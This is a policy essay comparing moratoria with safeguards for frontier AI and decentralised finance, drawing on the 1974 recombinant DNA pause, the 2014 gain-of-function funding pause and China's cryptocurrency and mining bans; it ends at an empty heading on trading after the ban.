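# Pausing AI and Decentralised Finance, or Building Safeguards: What Can Be Enforced and What Each Would Achieve

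## What a moratorium is and what the alternative consists of

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined activity, with a stated date or condition for ending it. People who fear a new technology often call for one. The usual reply is that development should continue while engineers and regulators build the safety measures, inspection methods and compliance-checking software that would make the technology governable. Both responses have advocates in artificial intelligence (AI) and in decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a shared public ledger carry out lending, trading and other financial services without a bank or broker.

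A government may be able to enforce a halt on one technology but not the other, because the two need very different resources. Developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, requires huge numbers of specialised chips and data centres that use about as much power as a city. A programmer with an internet connection can build a DeFi service.

### Halts, bans, licences and pacing

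A moratorium is a temporary halt, whereas a ban has no end date. Josh Horton's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (SRM360, 2025), which is about solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it), distinguishes the two by purpose. Lawmakers ban what they consider wrong or unacceptably risky. They adopt a moratorium to learn more about a risk, or to calm a dispute long enough to strike a bargain. Either way they have to say which activities and actors the rule covers, and for a moratorium they also have to say what would lift it. If those conditions are too vague, or nobody can meet them, the moratorium is a ban in practice. Horton thinks this happened to germ line gene therapy, which makes changes to human DNA that descendants would inherit.

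The proposed length of a moratorium is a good clue to its supporters' motives. Opponents of a technology want a moratorium that is as hard as possible to lift, as Just Security points out, while people who only want a safe space for research would settle for a short fixed term. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, studied twelve historical moratoria, from commercial whaling to human cloning, and found three basic purposes: managing a risk, marking a position in a conflict of principle, and helping parties to bargain. They also collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, most of which did not state explicitly what the halt would achieve or how.

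There is little precedent for setting the terms on which a moratorium should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most regulate only how a single state may leave. A fixed end date for an AI moratorium would be easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend the interval preparing for a burst of work. A council of experts could base the decision more closely on the actual risk, but governments may disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, plus a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is roughly the shortest time in which a frontier data centre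 has been built so far, so members could react if an outsider started building one.

Companies also make conditional promises of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to "pause development when necessary" and objects that the company gives too little detail on what would trigger the pause. Without that detail, the promise constrains the company little because it is almost impossible to break.

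A licensing rule, unlike a moratorium, has no expiry date and lets anyone who meets its conditions get permission to carry out the activity. Nobody may do so without that permission. Plans often combine licensing with a moratorium. A Narrow Path, a proposal reviewed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), combines licences for AI development with a treaty to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, for two decades. A licensing rule also becomes a ban in practice if the regulator never grants a licence.

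Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei runs Anthropic, which could continue training new models under pacing but not under a pause, and this is a reason to give his view somewhat less weight.

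*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a formal argument for going slowly, which supports pauses as well as pacing. In its model, scaling up a technology gradually lets society learn whether it is harmful and can leave time to fix it. A harmful technology becomes harmless at a rate $\lambda(l,t)$, where $l$ is the scale of use and $t$ is time. This rate never rises as $l$ grows, because harms are harder to fix at large scale. On that assumption, a year of safety work before mass adoption is worth at least as much as a year after it, and probably more.

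### How a frontier model is made, and where a halt could act

Only a few dozen advanced chip factories make the processors that AI needs. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres and wire them together so that they work on one problem. Engineers then start a training run, in which they feed text, images and computer code to a neural network, essentially a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts what comes next, software measures the error, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. This goes on for weeks or months. The computing power used in the run is called its compute, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

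A shorter round of training, called post-training, turns the raw predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and can use software tools. After testing the model, the company releases it, either by letting customers send requests to the company's own machines or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy. Running a trained model is called inference.

Authorities could step in at any of these points. Barnett and two colleagues graded the technical readiness of the tools authorities would need. "High" means no technological hurdle, "medium" means significant work remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and they describe their assessments as preliminary.

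| Stage | What a halt could do there | Readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Close plants, or cap their output | High for a closure that rivals can verify; medium for inspecting a plant that stays open |
| Data centre | Track chip shipments, inspect sites, gather chips in declared locations | High for tracking and inspection; medium for gathering the chips |
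| Training run | Limit the compute of a run and monitor the data centre | High; low for controls inside the chip or in software |
| Release | Restrict publication of weights, or admit only selected users | High |
| Use | Monitor data centres, and home computers if those can run the model | High for data centres; low for home computers |
| Research | Prohibit work that makes powerful models cheaper to train | Medium |

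The grades do not account for political feasibility. For example, closing the world's advanced chip plants presents no technological obstacle, but it would probably be among the least popular measures.

The stage at which a moratorium applies determines how broad enforcement must be. A halt on release leaves the model with the company, where staff can still use it and thieves can still steal it. A halt on use requires monitoring every machine that could run the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore argues for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards the controls must cover inference as well as training. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise limits training and collects chips in monitored data centres, while people keep using today's models. If a catastrophically dangerous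 model existed, even small clusters of chips capable of running it would need monitoring.

A limit on training compute (a compute threshold) does not by itself pause advances in AI capabilities. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would keep raising capabilities under the limit. Plans to halt AI therefore tend to add restrictions on research, which is far harder to define and police than a data centre.

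Moratoriums in other fields often restrict use but allow laboratory research. In 2019 a group of prominent gene-editing researchers and bioethicists called for a temporary moratorium on creating gene-edited children. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains that they did not mean to stop laboratory research. This approach makes sense if the laboratory stage is harmless, so whether it suits AI depends on how dangerous a trained but unreleased model can be.

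### A loan without a bank

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and that anyone can read. The network adds new transactions in blocks, each containing a reference to the previous one, so tampering with an old entry would be detectable. A smart contract is a program stored on this ledger. When a user sends it a valid instruction, the computers in the network run the code and record the result. The user's wallet holds a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from the user's address, which appears on the ledger without a name.

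Most people change ordinary money into cryptocurrency (the on-ramp) and back again (the off-ramp) through companies called exchanges. Exchanges can check passports and report suspicious customers, much as banks do.

Suppose a user owns ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and wants dollars without selling it. She sends ether worth 3,000 dollars to a lending contract and borrows 1,500 dollars in a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The collateral takes the place of a credit check, which is why services such as MakerDAO require users to lock up more than they borrow, as Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi*. Suppose this contract requires collateral worth at least 150 per cent of the loan. If she repays, she gets her ether back. If ether loses more than a quarter of its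 value before she repays, her deposit drops below 2,250 dollars and the contract automatically triggers a sale of the collateral to cover the debt. In a crash, these forced sales push prices down further and set off more forced sales, and DeFi has no central bank to stop the cycle.

The owner of an ordinary website can shut down its server, but a smart contract is stored on every computer that keeps the full ledger, and usually nobody can change its code after deployment. Its author has no special power over it unless the code grants some, such as a pause function or a key that permits upgrades. A court can order the holder of such a key to use it, but if no key exists, there may be nobody to order. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of compliance technology for cryptocurrency, describes the result as a regulatory gap in which no party is clearly accountable.

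Writing, deploying and using the code are also separate acts. A halt on new contracts leaves the old ones running, just as a halt on AI training leaves published weights in circulation. Regulators can still act on the people and services around a contract: the developers, the website through which most people use it, and the exchanges.

### Safeguards and RegTech

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk of a technology while people continue to develop and use it. The surplus collateral in the loan above is an example. An example in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has continuing, employee-like access to an AI company and checks whether it keeps its safety commitments.

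RegTech, or regulatory technology, is software or hardware that helps firms comply with rules, or helps authorities check that they do. Cryptocurrency exchanges use it for address screening. When a deposit arrives, software traces the sender's earlier transactions on the public ledger, looks for links to thefts or sanctioned parties, and produces a risk score. Mao and colleagues count 41 commercial platforms that offer compliance tools for cryptocurrency. Some developers want to go further with embedded supervision, in which the authority reads the blockchain directly. However, vendors have no common standard for risk scores, and exchanges cannot see much of what customers do once they move funds to their own wallets or into DeFi.

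An AI counterpart would be a chip that reports its own location, so an inspector could tell if somebody had moved it out of a declared data centre. Barnett and colleagues graded that tool "low" in 2025. Compliance technology is therefore further along in DeFi than in AI, even though it is harder to stop activity in DeFi.

Pausing overlaps with building safeguards more than advocates of either tend to admit. A treaty to halt AI training would need chip tracking and data-centre monitoring, and Barnett and colleagues stress that someone has to develop this infrastructure before it is needed. So anyone who wants a pause to be possible later has reason to want much of the same infrastructure built now.

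### Acting early, and acting selectively

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can control a technology early on, but knows too little about its harms then to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). He nevertheless proposed remedies, including keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and managing how entrenched a technology becomes.

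Authorities have done better since then than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of cases and finds that authorities did well where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with air pollution. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised machines and built precaution into equipment and routine. They struggled where technologies caused harm in new ways, and with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities.

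AI and DeFi seem to pose opposite problems. The dangers of DeFi are mostly familiar, and Aufiero and colleagues even say that every risk in it has a counterpart in traditional finance, but the means to control it are missing. Frontier AI's capabilities are very diffuse and poorly understood, but its data centres, like nuclear plants, are large, expensive and few. This makes AI easier to control, but only as long as dangerous models need such data centres.

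Differential technological development means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. The approach is an alternative to stopping everything or stopping nothing, and the term comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom started from the premise that people get around bans on commercially valuable technologies. He limited this claim, though, to technologies that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. DeFi fits that description well, but frontier AI currently does not. The principle also does not settle which technologies count as protective. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among those worth having early, because it could help against other risks.

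A working paper, *Differential technology development*, later took up the idea. In its successor, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink and colleagues explain that the idea requires people to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and change the order in which technologies arrive. They think both are "sometimes viable".

Slowing everything could backfire. In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations supply the defence, and small ones, which lag $T$ years behind, are the attackers. If capabilities grow at a rate $g$ per year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

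$$\frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T$$

where $s$ and $o$ stand for how readily science yields each sort. Faster growth raises the ratio, so a general slowdown favours the attackers. The effect shrinks if AI hands small groups a share of the newest capabilities, and vanishes if it hands them all of them. This is a decent argument against slowing science as a whole. It is much weaker against a halt on one dangerous activity, and it leaves out the case in which the danger comes from the leading developer's own systems.

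### Questions for any halt

A moratorium requires lawmakers to define what is forbidden. A limit on compute is easy to write down because compute can be expressed as a number, but it is only loosely related to danger. "Research that increases general-purpose AI capabilities" is much vaguer. "Decentralised" is also vague, since a service described that way may have a company, a website and a key that lets someone pause it.

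Enforcing a moratorium requires both detecting breaches and being able to stop them. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, and their chips have an owner and a physical location. A blockchain shows every transaction but conceals who made it. A smart contract without a pause function has no owner or physical location, so enforcement shifts towards exchanges and individual people.

A moratorium provides time, which is useful only if people use it well. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The drawbacks of a moratorium include lost benefits, work that moves abroad or out of sight, and the surveillance powers a government acquires to enforce it. Like a moratorium, safeguards need someone to define compliance, notice when a company falls short, and have the power to respond.

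## The genetic engineering pause of 1974 and the virus research pause of 2014

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. They usually attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome. They then put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a standard laboratory bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. This caused concern because other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and bacteria can pass plasmids to one another.

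Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from a virus that carries tumour genes, and a colleague worried about this DNA getting into *E. coli*. Berg shelved the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But Time's *Doomsday* reported that by 1974 other laboratories were requesting plasmids, some for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

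### What the 1974 letter covered

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, acting as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published an open letter. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.
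- Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself independently, such as a plasmid.

Biologists could still join other animal DNA to plasmids, but the signatories wanted them to think carefully first. They admitted that they were acting on a potential risk and had few data on the hazards.

The condition for ending the pause was vague. Scientists were to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". However, the signatories called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the pause would be reconsidered.

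Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the pause as "universally observed". The letter set up no inspections, so this can only mean that no breach came to light.

### Crippled bacteria and graded laboratories

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with suitable containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, with stricter precautions at each step, but recommended deferring a few, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes.

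The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Each permitted experiment received two grades. The first, from P1 to P4, covered the laboratory's precautions. P1 meant ordinary good practice, as in a hospital's microbiology laboratory. P3 required inward airflow through the whole laboratory, and at P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

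The second grade was for the bacterium, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which seldom settles in the human gut. For EK2, biologists had to disable it further, so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), they could do this by making the bacterium sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut, and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 meant that tests in animals had confirmed the result.

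The pause ended before this safeguard existed. Berg and colleagues expected disabled strains "in the near future", and NIH had certified the first one by January 1977 (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). The Asilomar terms required such a strain for putting a whole animal-virus genome into bacteria. So the halt on the experiments that had worried Berg most lasted about two years longer than the official seven months. The 1976 guidelines also ruled out six classes of experiment for the time being, including work with the genes for botulinum toxin and the deliberate release of any recombinant organism.

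NIH set the grades high and lowered them as evidence came in. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that the laboratory strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH relaxed the rules in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard.

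It is therefore hard to credit the pause with preventing a disaster. It probably had few drawbacks and a more modest benefit, which was to leave biologists with rules that the public could accept. Those rules were still in use, in updated form, when NIH (2026) proposed a replacement in August 2026.

### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that may make a virus more transmissible or more deadly. Virologists do them to learn which mutations to look out for in nature, but an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, two groups reported in 2012 that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and their reports prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

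Two years later, US government laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for some of this research. U.S. Government (2014) guidance limited the pause to influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered experiments reasonably expected to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. Computer modelling, work on isolated genes and most testing of natural viruses could continue. Agencies stopped contract work but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

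NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that when the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had covered 21 projects, 10 of which later received funding through case-by-case exemptions. The pause therefore kept at most 11 projects from going ahead.

Even this narrow rule covered work that it should have exempted. KBIA (2014) reported that one flu researcher's stop-work order included surveillance of circulating viruses, and that MERS researchers objected to a halt during an outbreak. Official guidance issued the following month stated that flu surveillance should generally continue.

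It may also have missed work that it should have caught. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an informal NIH committee allowed planned experiments in Wuhan. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group. The result also does not prove that the committee broke the rule, which depended on what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand. But the people applying that test worked for the agency that funded the research, which is a potential conflict of interest.

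The pause was to end when the government adopted a policy for funding such studies. Officials planned on 12 months but took more than three years, partly because their advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017.

Under the replacement policy, a panel at the health department reviewed risky proposals before they received funding. It applied eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long warned about this research, thought that criterion almost useless. If the question is whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer it. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, wanted to see the review working before the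 moratorium ended.

ASPR's *Research Reviews*, an official record, shows that the panel reviewed only four projects while the rule was in force, two of which the 2014 pause had already covered. The review that justified lifting the pause was therefore rarely used, perhaps because few laboratories proposed such work, or perhaps because officials referred too little of it.

### From a pause to a ban

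In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline (Reason, 2025). Meanwhile, funding agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

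The policy finally appeared in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has no end date, so it is a ban on funding rather than a pause. It applies to any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. It prohibits funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A new independent body must review borderline proposals.

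Scientists have to judge for themselves, in writing, whether their work falls under the definition. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous work, they can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. That penalty gives them good reason to avoid any work the definition might cover, and nobody knows exactly what it covers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, as saying the possible results ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that ASM, the microbiologists' society, objected that shutting down such broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

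Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until NIH had its own requirements in place.

### Why these halts held, and where they did not reach

The usual explanation is that few laboratories could do the work, they shared a public funder, and the halts were narrow and had a clear end. The evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

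NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce the 1976 guidelines by withholding money, without any new law. This power can extend abroad. The 2014 pause put on hold bird flu proposals by Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands. But the guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and a funder cannot withhold money from a company that spends its own. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have covered industry, but none reached a vote of either full chamber, so NIH had to rely on companies to comply voluntarily. The gap remains, and according to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a statute.

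Local government was able to give research rules legal force. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A review board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council made those rules binding on everyone in the city.

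The small size of the field probably helped the 1974 pause, when the technique was about two years old. It may have helped even more that nobody was making money from the technique. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the methods had no practical application yet, so a laboratory that paused lost some time and perhaps a discovery, but no customers. Within a few years bacteria were producing insulin and growth hormone, and asking laboratories to pause would have been much harder.

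A narrow definition limits the disruption a halt causes, as the tuberculosis projects suspended under the broader 2025 order suggest. Even with a narrow definition, officials in 2014 still had to judge each project individually.

A clear end condition looks like the least important factor. The 1974 pause had a vague one and ended on schedule, while the 2014 pause had a clearer one and lasted three times as long as planned. The biologists of 1974 had a meeting scheduled, whereas in 2014 the government controlled both the pause and the work needed to end it, and faced no obvious consequences for being late.

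Neither pause could stop a government working in secret. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975 but kept running a large covert weapons programme. Its scientists later used genetic engineering to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to what the Berg letter had asked everyone to defer. No outsider could check whether they did any such work during the seven-month pause.

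### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want to pause AI often point to these cases, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to the largest training runs listed gain-of-function research among its precedents. The comparison is persuasive because the biologists acted on a plausible danger before anyone had been hurt, and they gave up very little. Berg later suggested that the success of recombinant DNA technology may owe much to this early caution.

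Berg also made the best argument against relying on the model. Writing in *Nature* in 2008 about emerging technologies, he argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions must help settle the rules early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Frontier AI is already past that point. Companies do most of the work with their own money and sell the results, so no funding agency can halt it by withholding grants, and a company that pauses could lose customers to one that does not. An AI moratorium would therefore need legal force from the start, which Congress never gave the recombinant DNA rules. It would have one advantage over the 1974 pause, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a flask of bacteria.

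A harder difference to overcome is how researchers would use the time. By the end of Asilomar, biologists knew they wanted to build a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, and they knew how to build and test it. AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent safeguard, so a pause that ends only when they find one could last indefinitely.

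## China's ban on cryptocurrency trading and mining

The US government could pause virus research by withholding grants. Cryptocurrency has no such funder, so a government that wants to stop it has to act on the businesses and infrastructure around it. China has tried this more thoroughly than any other large country. It restricted banks first, then exchanges, and finally the computers that run the Bitcoin network. The ban covers virtual currencies in general, including the tokens used in DeFi, although most of the evidence about its effects concerns Bitcoin.

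### From bank accounts to power supplies

In December 2013 the People's Bank of China (the central bank) and four other agencies declared Bitcoin a virtual commodity, not a currency. They barred banks and payment companies from trading it, insuring it or settling transactions in it. Individuals could still buy it at their own risk, and exchanges could stay open if they registered their websites and checked customers' identities. Over the next few months the central bank pressed banks and payment companies to stop serving the exchanges. Customers found it harder to deposit yuan, but trading continued.

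In September 2017 seven agencies banned initial coin offerings, in which a project raises money by selling newly created tokens to the public. Organisers had to return the money. The agencies also barred trading platforms from exchanging yuan for tokens, or one token for another, and threatened to shut the websites and apps of platforms that disobeyed. The biggest mainland exchanges stopped trading in yuan within about two months. Binance, now the world's largest exchange, also withdrew from the mainland that year, according to AMBCrypto's *Binance's biggest market is China despite a crypto ban in the country*. Exchanges based abroad could still serve Chinese customers over the internet.

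Mining remained legal until 2021. Bitcoin has no bank to approve new entries in its ledger, so specialised computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next block of entries and receives new bitcoin. This takes a lot of electricity, a physical resource the authorities could control. In May 2021 a government committee on financial stability called for a crackdown. In June Sichuan, a province with cheap hydropower, told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within days. In September the national planning agency prohibited new mining projects and told provinces to wind down existing ones, which had to pay a surcharge on their electricity in the meantime. The state newspaper Global Times (2021) reported that the authorities wanted to limit financial risk and help meet China's carbon targets.

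The same month, the central bank and nine other bodies, including the police ministry and the supreme court, closed most of the gaps the earlier rules had left for traders. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* prohibits exchanging, pricing and issuing virtual currencies as a business. Banks may not open accounts for these businesses, move money for them or accept virtual currency as collateral. Internet companies may not sell them advertising, and no company may register a name containing "cryptocurrency". Overseas exchanges break the law if they serve Chinese residents, and anyone in China who knowingly helps them with marketing, payments or technical support is liable.

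The notice does not prohibit owning cryptocurrency, but it gives investors little protection. A court can declare their trades void, and investors must bear their own losses.

In February 2026 eight agencies replaced this notice with a new one. Liao, Xia and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that speculation had intensified again since 2025. The new notice keeps the ban on trading businesses and mining, and extends it to tokens that Chinese companies issue abroad through entities they control. It does not define control. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, token holders vote on how to run a service, so supposedly no one is responsible for it. The lawyers expect regulators to look for responsible people by checking who received the first tokens and who starts the important proposals.

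### How much mining stopped

Engineers measure mining by its hashrate, the number of guesses at the puzzle that machines make each second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from the ledger, which records how hard the puzzle was and how quickly miners solved it.

That total fell by 38 per cent in June 2021. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this was roughly China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners all switched off at about the same time. The drop is the best evidence that the ban had a large immediate effect, because measuring it does not depend on knowing where any particular machine was.

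Estimating each country's share is much harder. A lone miner rarely wins, so most join pools, which combine their guesses and divide the rewards. A pool can see the IP address of each mining facility that connects to it, which usually indicates the facility's location. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, collected country totals from three or four pools that together had 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hashrate. It assumed that the rest of the network was distributed across countries in the same way.

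The best-known estimates for later years come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining services company Luxor. It combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of the software that runs on them, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026).

| Period | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
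| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The ban explains at most part of the decline from 75.5 per cent, because China had already lost much of its share by April 2021, before the crackdown (Rauchs, 2021). Pools once headquartered in China also dominated Cambridge's sample, so the early figures may have been too high.

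The figure of zero is even less reliable, because miners can hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network or other relay in another country. Cambridge found sizeable shares for Germany and Ireland, where it knows of no meaningful mining. Using a distant relay normally costs miners money, because a block that arrives late may earn nothing. But in the summer of 2021, Chinese miners had good reason to accept that cost to hide their location.

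The apparent recovery in September has the same explanation. Nobody could have built hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining in one month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concludes that many miners had probably kept working behind foreign relays, and switched to local ones once they felt safer. Rauchs had taken a 20 per cent rebound in worldwide hashrate over July and August as a sign that Chinese machines were running again overseas, but some of those machines may have stayed in China.

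The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's map of bitcoin mining by country ends in January 2022. Its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) relied instead on a survey of 49 mining firms, and people who mine illegally have little reason to answer a survey. A Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's share of global bitcoin mining at 14 per cent according to Hashrate Index, but at 15 to 20 per cent according to CryptoQuant, another data firm.

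Sales of mining machines give a partial check. Canaan, one of the largest manufacturers, made 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024, according to company filings cited in the same story. So the ban seems to have suppressed new investment for a year or more before its effect faded. Canaan could sell the machines openly because China prohibits mining but not the manufacture or sale of mining equipment. This looks like a serious gap in the ban, because a handful of manufacturers would be much easier to police than thousands of hidden sites.

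Local incentives also weakened enforcement. The central government made provinces responsible for it, but some provinces have more electricity than they can sell. One miner in Xinjiang, in the far west, told Reuters that much of the region's energy "cannot be transmitted out", so people use it for mining. Some local governments had also built too many data centres, which left them with spare computing capacity.

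Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that China had about 115 EH/s of hashrate in the third quarter of 2026, third behind the United States and Russia. That was 8 per cent less than a year earlier, and he attributes the fall to enforcement in Xinjiang. He may well be right, because the US and Russian totals did not fall over the year, even though low bitcoin prices were pushing miners out of business worldwide.

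Even so, China now probably has more mining capacity, measured in hashrate, than when mining was legal. Cambridge's figures for the United States imply that the entire world had about 149 EH/s in January 2021, compared with the 115 EH/s figure for China. Chinese miners are not necessarily using more electricity than before the ban, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same amount.

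### Where the miners and companies went

US hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, according to Cambridge. Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang and had cheap power, reached 18 per cent of global hashrate by August 2021. Power cuts then forced miners there to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes and pursued unregistered operators. By 2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of Hashrate Index's top ten.

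The move abroad may have defeated one purpose of the ban, since Cambridge cites research suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. In 2020 Chinese miners moved their machines to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was abundant, and the province's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 per cent. Miners who left China gave up that clean power. China could still count the electricity saved at home towards its carbon targets.

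Companies moved too. Huobi, an exchange founded in Beijing, closed its mainland customers' accounts by the end of 2021 and continued operating elsewhere. Canaan, which began in China, is now based in Singapore. Hong Kong, which has its own financial laws, licenses exchanges and has had a law on stablecoins since August 2025. Liao and colleagues think Hong Kong's approach lets China keep a foothold in the industry while prohibiting it on the mainland.

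### Trading after the ban

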